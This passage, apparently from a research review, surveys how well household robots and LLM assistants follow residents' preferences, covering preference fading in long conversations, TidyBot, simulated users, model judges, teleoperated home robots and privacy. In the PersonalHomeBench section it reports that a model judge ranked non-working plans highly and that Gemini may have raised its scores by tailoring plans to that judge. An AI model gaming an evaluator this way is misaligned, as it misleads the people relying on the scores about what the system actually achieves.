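A long task can reduce preference adherence in two ways. The first is by giving the robot more chances to fail. While cooking for a family, a robot may make 20 separate choices that affect a resident who avoids butter. If it gets each choice right 98 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right in only 67 percent of runs, even though its accuracy doesn't fall as the task goes on.

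The other possibility is that the preference loses its influence as the context fills up with other material. The robot might then get 98 percent of the early choices right and 80 percent of the late ones. Repeating the preference before each choice could fix this, but it would do little for a robot whose errors have another cause.

We can't distinguish the two by the number of steps in a run, because failure also makes runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. This happened in LongAct when HoloMind ran without its critic and used almost eight times as many object actions. GPT-5 took about five times as many movement steps as a person but handled objects less than half as often, so it probably spent much of its runs searching.

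### How preferences fade in conversation

The best evidence that preferences lose their effect over a long interaction comes from chatbots. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents a benchmark called PrefEval. A user states a preference, such as disliking jazz, and later asks a question whose usual answer would violate it, such as what to do in New Orleans. The benchmark keeps the preference and the question the same and varies the amount of unrelated conversation between them.

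The table shows how often models followed the preference when recommending restaurants on a trip. Ten turns of conversation are about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 300 turns are about 103,000. The reminder is a sentence, placed before the question, that tells the model to consider the user's earlier preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
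|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

After ten turns, the models could still find the preference but didn't use it without a reminder, which was enough to make nearly all of them follow it. The same was true of o1-preview after 300 turns, but by then the reminder no longer helped GPT-4o much, so GPT-4o could probably no longer find the preference.

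Much of the fading also happens early. Across all 20 topics, six older models followed 62 to 80 percent of preferences when the question came almost immediately, but only 18 to 32 percent after about 1,000 tokens, a length well within what these models can handle.

Claude 3 Sonnet became better at following the user's first preference when the user stated more preferences during the conversation, even on unrelated topics. Simple compounding would not predict this. Zhao and colleagues suspect that each new preference draws the model's attention to the earlier ones.

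Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer models on longer histories of 100 invented users. In their main test of history length, the user never states the preference outright. For example, someone plans to try the gym, later complains that they can't stick to it, and finally mentions enjoying a dance class. The model then answers a question about keeping fit, and a judge model scores the answer from 1 to 5.

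As the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell significantly at every step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline, but Guo and colleagues suggest that models like it may not have been using the preferences much in the first place.

The extra conversations sat between the remarks about the gym and the dance class, so part of this decline may come from having to connect evidence that was further apart, rather than from fading. Guo and colleagues also kept the history at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the unrelated material to the end, which put the remarks closer together and further from the question. Both GPT-5 models did significantly worse, so distance from the question seems to matter in itself, at least for them. DeepSeek's decline in this comparison was not significant.

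Length is not always the main problem. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a life event, such as a promotion, has changed what a user wants. Given the full six-month history, GPT-6 Astra answered 28.5 percent of 200 such questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 percent. Given only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,000 tokens, they scored 27.0 and 58.0 percent. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had trouble working out the new preference even when the context was short. The comparison did not cover preferences that had stayed the same, which a model might simply lose track of in a long history.

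All three studies concern conversation rather than robots. A robot's context fills up with observations and its own actions, which may distract a model more or less than small talk does. A robot's harness can also repeat a preference whenever it is relevant. But a harness like HoloMind could also lose a preference when the high-level planner passes single goals to the parts that carry them out. If the high-level planner writes "make an omelet" without mentioning oat milk, the low-level planner may never receive the preference, even in a short task.

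### The same preference in a short and a long chore

ADAPT's oracle robot left toast unbuttered, and models in PBP made ordering errors even when the preference was known. Task length may have contributed to both, but neither benchmark tested the same preference in a short and a long version of one chore, which would isolate the effect of length.

For example, a robot could learn from several mornings that the resident puts oat milk in her eggs. In the short version of the test, it makes her an omelet. In the long version, it first clears the table, loads the dishwasher and waters the plants, then makes the same omelet with the same two cartons of milk in the fridge. The test would score which milk the robot chooses and separately count the runs in which it never gets to the eggs. A third version, with the omelet first and the other jobs afterward, would show whether a drop in the score came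 from what the robot had already done or from having a longer list of jobs.

To test whether task length reduces adherence to habits more than adherence to stated rules, experimenters would repeat all this with a robot given "use oat milk in eggs" as a house rule. Reliably detecting a drop from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 runs of each version, which is feasible in simulation.

No study of household robots appears to have run this comparison. The closest is the house-hunting test by Li and colleagues, who increased the number of unsuitable homes from 12 to 57. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, fell from 42.6 to 15.3 percent. But the extra homes also gave the agent more wrong answers to choose from, so we can't attribute the drop to length alone. Li and colleagues also varied how many recent turns an agent could see. Accuracy was higher with ten turns than with none, but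 began to decline beyond 15.

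## Simulated residents, real rooms and real people

The robots in these experiments work in simulated homes, mostly for invented residents. Their scores apply to a real home only if people behave roughly as the simulated residents do and a physical robot can perform the actions the model outputs. One earlier study used a physical robot, though not in anyone's home.

### TidyBot: from a few examples to a general rule

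In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that puts objects away according to one person's preferences. The user types a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarizes the examples as a rule that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The model then applies the rule to objects the user never mentioned, such as a beige shirt.

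The rule also makes objects easier for the robot to recognize. Its image classifier only has to tell light clothing from dark clothing, and it did this kind of sorting correctly 95.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent when it had to pick the exact name of each object in the scene.

Wu and colleagues first tested the language model in text, on 96 scenarios with two to five containers each. Every container came with two example objects and two new ones to place.

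| What the model received | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples | 45.6% |
| Examples | 78.5% |
| Examples, which it first summarized as a rule | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Writing out the rule added 12.7 points, which agrees with the later PBP results. Common sense alone placed fewer than half of the objects correctly, so a high score here depends on the user's examples.

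The physical robot then tidied eight sets of ten objects, three times each, and put 85.0 percent of the 240 objects in the right container. Its overhead camera located 92.5 percent of the objects. Of those, the classifier identified 95.5 percent correctly and the robot successfully moved 96.2 percent. Multiplying these three figures gives 85.0 percent. The language model chose the right container every time for the category it received, so all the errors came from locating, classifying and moving objects.

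Most of the later benchmarks simplify these steps. If a breakfast required six objects and the robot had an 85 percent chance of handling each one successfully, it would succeed with all six in only 38 percent of runs, even if it made every choice correctly. Newer robots may handle objects better, but TidyBot also had help that a home wouldn't provide. Wu and colleagues mounted cameras above the room and programmed in the position of every container.

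TidyBot's job is much easier than inferring a routine. The user picks the examples, names the objects and states where each one goes, so the robot can take every example as a preference. A robot that learns by watching has to work out which of a resident's actions reflect preferences. A shirt on a chair may be there because the resident likes it there or because they went to bed late. A routine also has an order, while each of TidyBot's placements is a separate choice. In PBP, even GPT-5.5 was worse at naming order preferences than placement preferences.

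Earlier researchers had taught robots personal preferences about tidying without language models. Abdo and colleagues (2015) used collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of people who chose similarly. Kang and colleagues (2018) used spatial relationships between objects, and Kapelyukh and Johns (2022) represented each person's taste as a set of learned numbers. These methods needed large collections of preferences from many people or from simulations. TidyBot needed only a few examples from one person because it used a language model, which already had general knowledge about objects.

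Forty people also judged whether TidyBot's placements or those of the strongest alternative method better fitted somebody else's examples. They preferred TidyBot's in 47 percent of cases and the alternative's in 19 percent, and rated the rest equal. This is good evidence that TidyBot interprets examples much as people do, but it doesn't show how satisfied people would be with the placements in their own homes.

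### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In the same 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer, and the same GPT-5.2 agent served them all.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with some. Zhou and colleagues also combined several measures into a 0-to-100 index of how closely a simulator resembles people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

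The simulators were too helpful. A person might start by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would also give a full name, email address, order number and the date. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people, and 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, and simulators were more likely to suggest another approach.

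Simulated users also rated the agent differently from people. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for human-likeness and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, but 0.15 points lower for task success. People rated 70.6 percent of the runs that failed the benchmark's automatic check as successes, and about a third of the runs that passed it as failures or only partial successes.

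These results come from customer service, so the differences may not be the same size in homes. Their direction still suggests how a simulated resident might distort a preference score.

| Difference from people | Likely effect on a preference score |
|---|---|
| The simulator volunteers details | Raises it, because the robot has less to find out |
| The simulator answers patiently and clearly | Raises it, especially for robots that ask a lot |
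| The simulator complains less about mistakes | Lowers it for robots that learn from corrections |
| The simulator rates the experience generously | Raises satisfaction ratings |
| An automatic check accepts too few outcomes | Lowers it when a person would accept another outcome |

The first effect shouldn't matter much in ADAPT, because the resident never volunteers anything. The second probably does matter, because the resident keeps answering through all 22 questions. In LUDIUS, residents mostly choose from prepared reactions, which limits both how much unplanned help they can give and how much they can surprise the robot.

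An assistant's results can differ greatly depending on whether simulated users volunteer their preferences. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou et al., 2026) tested a car assistant with 50 invented drivers. One version of each driver volunteered travel preferences, and the other gave them only when asked. When drivers canceled a stop, the assistant satisfied their preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often if they volunteered them. The effect was inconsistent when drivers wanted to add a breakfast stop. For drivers who wanted to avoid tolls, volunteering changed the satisfaction rate by +4, −36 or +14 points, depending on which model played the driver.

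It's also hard to make a simulator more realistic just by changing its prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

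This would be fairly easy with ADAPT, since its breakfasts are entirely in text. Real participants could order breakfast and answer the robot's questions according to their own tastes. Scoring would be the main difficulty, because ADAPT needs a handwritten function for every preference, and some participants might not know what they wanted until the robot asked. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem because its participants played customers whose wishes were already written down, so it may understate how much a simulated resident differs from someone at home.

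### Comfort or less air conditioning

Zhu and colleagues also tested a home assistant that controls thermostats, fans and blinds. They invented 50 residents and created four versions of each. Two versions cared most about comfort, and two cared most about running the air conditioner for less time. Within each pair, one version volunteered its preferences and the other waited to be asked.

In one task, the assistant had to prepare the home before the resident arrived, and the arrival time changed. In the other, it had to keep a bedroom comfortable until a set time while the room grew warmer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the assistant satisfied the preference of the comfort-first residents.

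| Model playing the resident | Preparing the home | Keeping the bedroom comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0 | 72.0 |

The assistant served comfort-first residents better in every case, but this doesn't necessarily mean it paid more attention to them, because each group had its own test for satisfaction. The second task was to keep the bedroom comfortable, so an assistant that had no information about the resident might satisfy a comfort-first resident just by doing the task. To satisfy the other group, it had to do the same task with less air conditioning. Testing an assistant without access to the resident's priorities would show how much of the gap between the groups comes from the task itself.

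The gap is still a useful warning that an average score across all residents could hide an assistant that works well mainly for people whose preferences match its default behavior. Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as a hypothesis to test with real users.

The choice of simulator also affected the result. With the same assistant, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the bedroom gap was 53 points when Opus simulated the residents and 72 when Gemini did. The published margins of error reflect variation within the simulation, so they don't measure how far either figure is from what real residents would experience.

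### Satisfaction according to a model

Another approach is to have a language model judge whether the residents would be satisfied. *PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for smart homes with appliances but no robot. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated most of the data, including 1,100 households with invented residents, and also acted as the judge.

In one type of task, the model being tested writes a plan for the appliances, such as what to switch off and whom to notify after an accident. The judge reads descriptions of the residents and ranks the plans of 11 model configurations, from each resident's point of view and for the household as a whole. A separate check counts how many steps in each plan the software could run. The table shows some results from when models had to use tools to look up information about the household.

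| Model | Plan ranked first | Steps that could run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 | 22.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 7.4% | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 5.5% | 41.5% |

If the judge had chosen at random, each configuration would have come first about 9 percent of the time. The judge most often chose plans that almost never worked, and the plans with the most working steps came first less often than chance would predict. It seems to have judged plans by how good they sounded. A resident would judge them by what happened in the house, and most of these plans would have done very little there.

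Gemini may have favored its own writing, but that can't fully explain why it placed first. When the models received all the household information directly, Gemini ranked its own plan first only 12.0 percent of the time and GPT-4's 19.3 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues still report Gemini's results separately to reduce the risk of bias.

A further experiment suggests that the judge's scores depend little on whether a plan works. When Gemini revised its plans using the judge's comments, the share of steps that could run rose from 3.0 to 42.8 percent, but the judge's average score rose only from 3.38 to 3.52 out of 5. In the version with video from real homes, the share of steps that could run rose less, from 40.5 to 49.6 percent, but the average score rose more, from 3.25 to 4.24. The same judge supplied the comments and the final scores, so Gemini may have raised its scores partly by tailoring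 its plans to this judge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked four people to check the judge's scores. None of them disagreed completely, and they agreed with each other more than 65 percent of the time. But they were reviewing scores the judge had already given, which is easier than scoring independently, and the households were invented. A stronger check would have people rank plans for their own homes without seeing the judge's ranking.

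### What home robots do in late 2026

Home robots in late 2026 still depend heavily on people. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoid robots to clean homes while human operators control them remotely. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarizes what happened when a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked the service. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

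Tau had done only about 200 cleanings by then. Its cofounder told the magazine that the robot no longer needs an operator for vacuuming and mopping. It still needs one to load the dishwasher, make the bed or scrub the bathtub, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* (2026), a Greek report based on Reuters. One customer thought the robot wiped a surface quite well but did less well on the bathtub.

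In October 2025, the American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. The Wall Street Journal tested it for a day that month, and SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO didn't complete any task on its own. 1X's chief executive has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. For unfamiliar chores, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to control the robot through a virtual-reality headset. Cooking is disabled at first, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, so NEO couldn't yet make the breakfasts in ADAPT. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption of home humanoids to take years.

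These reports cover what the robots can do, how well they clean and how much they cost, but include no preference-adherence scores. TidyBot's published 85 percent comes from a physical robot, but it was measured in a test room with prepared preferences. A comparable result from a home would need residents to state or demonstrate their own preferences, then judge the robot's work over several visits.

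It would also have to separate the robot's contribution from the operator's. If a resident asks for the pillows to be stacked a certain way, a remote operator can do it. That would please the resident but wouldn't show that the robot had learned anything. If another operator took over the following week, the result would depend on whether the company had passed the request on.

Remote operation may not teach a robot much about individual residents either. Tau and 1X train their models on data from remote sessions. If the data show how an operator made a bed but not what the resident had asked for, a robot could learn the operator's choice as the norm. Something similar probably happened in ADAPT when a model learned only to copy the teacher's actions.

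### The privacy cost of learning habits

A robot that learns habits by watching has to collect a lot of information about the people it lives with. In Wang and Srivastava's illness experiment, nobody told the robot that a resident was ill, but anyone who read its record of sightings could see that the resident had stopped leaving the house and kept a glass by the bed.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much deleting such records would reduce accuracy. On the first day of the illness's return, the simplest method lost about twice as much accuracy without its sightings from the first illness as with them. This result comes from only three simulated households, but it shows why a developer might want to keep detailed records indefinitely. The written notes took up less space and never mentioned the illness, but they were much less useful when it returned.

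Keeping the robot out of certain rooms has a similar drawback. 1X lets NEO's owner mark places the robot may not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. But as SMARTmania points out, the robot then can't clean the bathroom. In the illness experiment, a robot kept out of the bedroom would not have found the glass.

1X has several other protections for sessions with a remote employee. The owner schedules each session and has to let the employee connect, and lights on the robot's head change color while the employee is connected. The company also promises to blur people in the video, though this doesn't hide things like letters on a table. Owners can refuse to share data for training, although the chief executive has described sharing it as part of a social contract with early buyers.

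These measures mostly concern what the company and its employees see. A robot that works without an operator could still build up a detailed record of the household, which other residents and guests may not have agreed to and which a hacker could access. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that some people compare remote operators to human housekeepers, who also see the inside of a home, but a housekeeper usually leaves after a few hours and doesn't keep a searchable record of where everyone was.

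Running the model on a computer in the home would keep more of this information private, but small models are often less capable. On PersonalHomeBench questions that required looking up facts about a household, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run locally, answered 56.4 percent correctly, compared with 77.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may be different now. AdaHome got good results with a small model, but it used a formula to choose the settings.

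A robot can also collect less data by asking residents about their habits instead of watching them. For example, it could ask whether someone takes milk in their eggs rather than record them in the kitchen for a month. REVOIR needed only about two questions per breakfast. Residents can decline to answer any question, but they don't have that choice about each thing a robot learns by watching. Asking works less well for habits that people don't notice themselves, and for changes, such as an illness, that they may not want to discuss.

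How much observation people would accept is harder to establish. NEO's privacy settings reflect what 1X expects its customers to want, and Tau's bookings show that some people will let a remotely operated robot into their home for an hour. But Tau's customers chose to try an experimental product, and a short visit is very different from months of observation. A useful study would show residents a month of a robot's actual records, tell them who could see those records and how much better the robot would work if it kept them, and ask what they wanted to delete.
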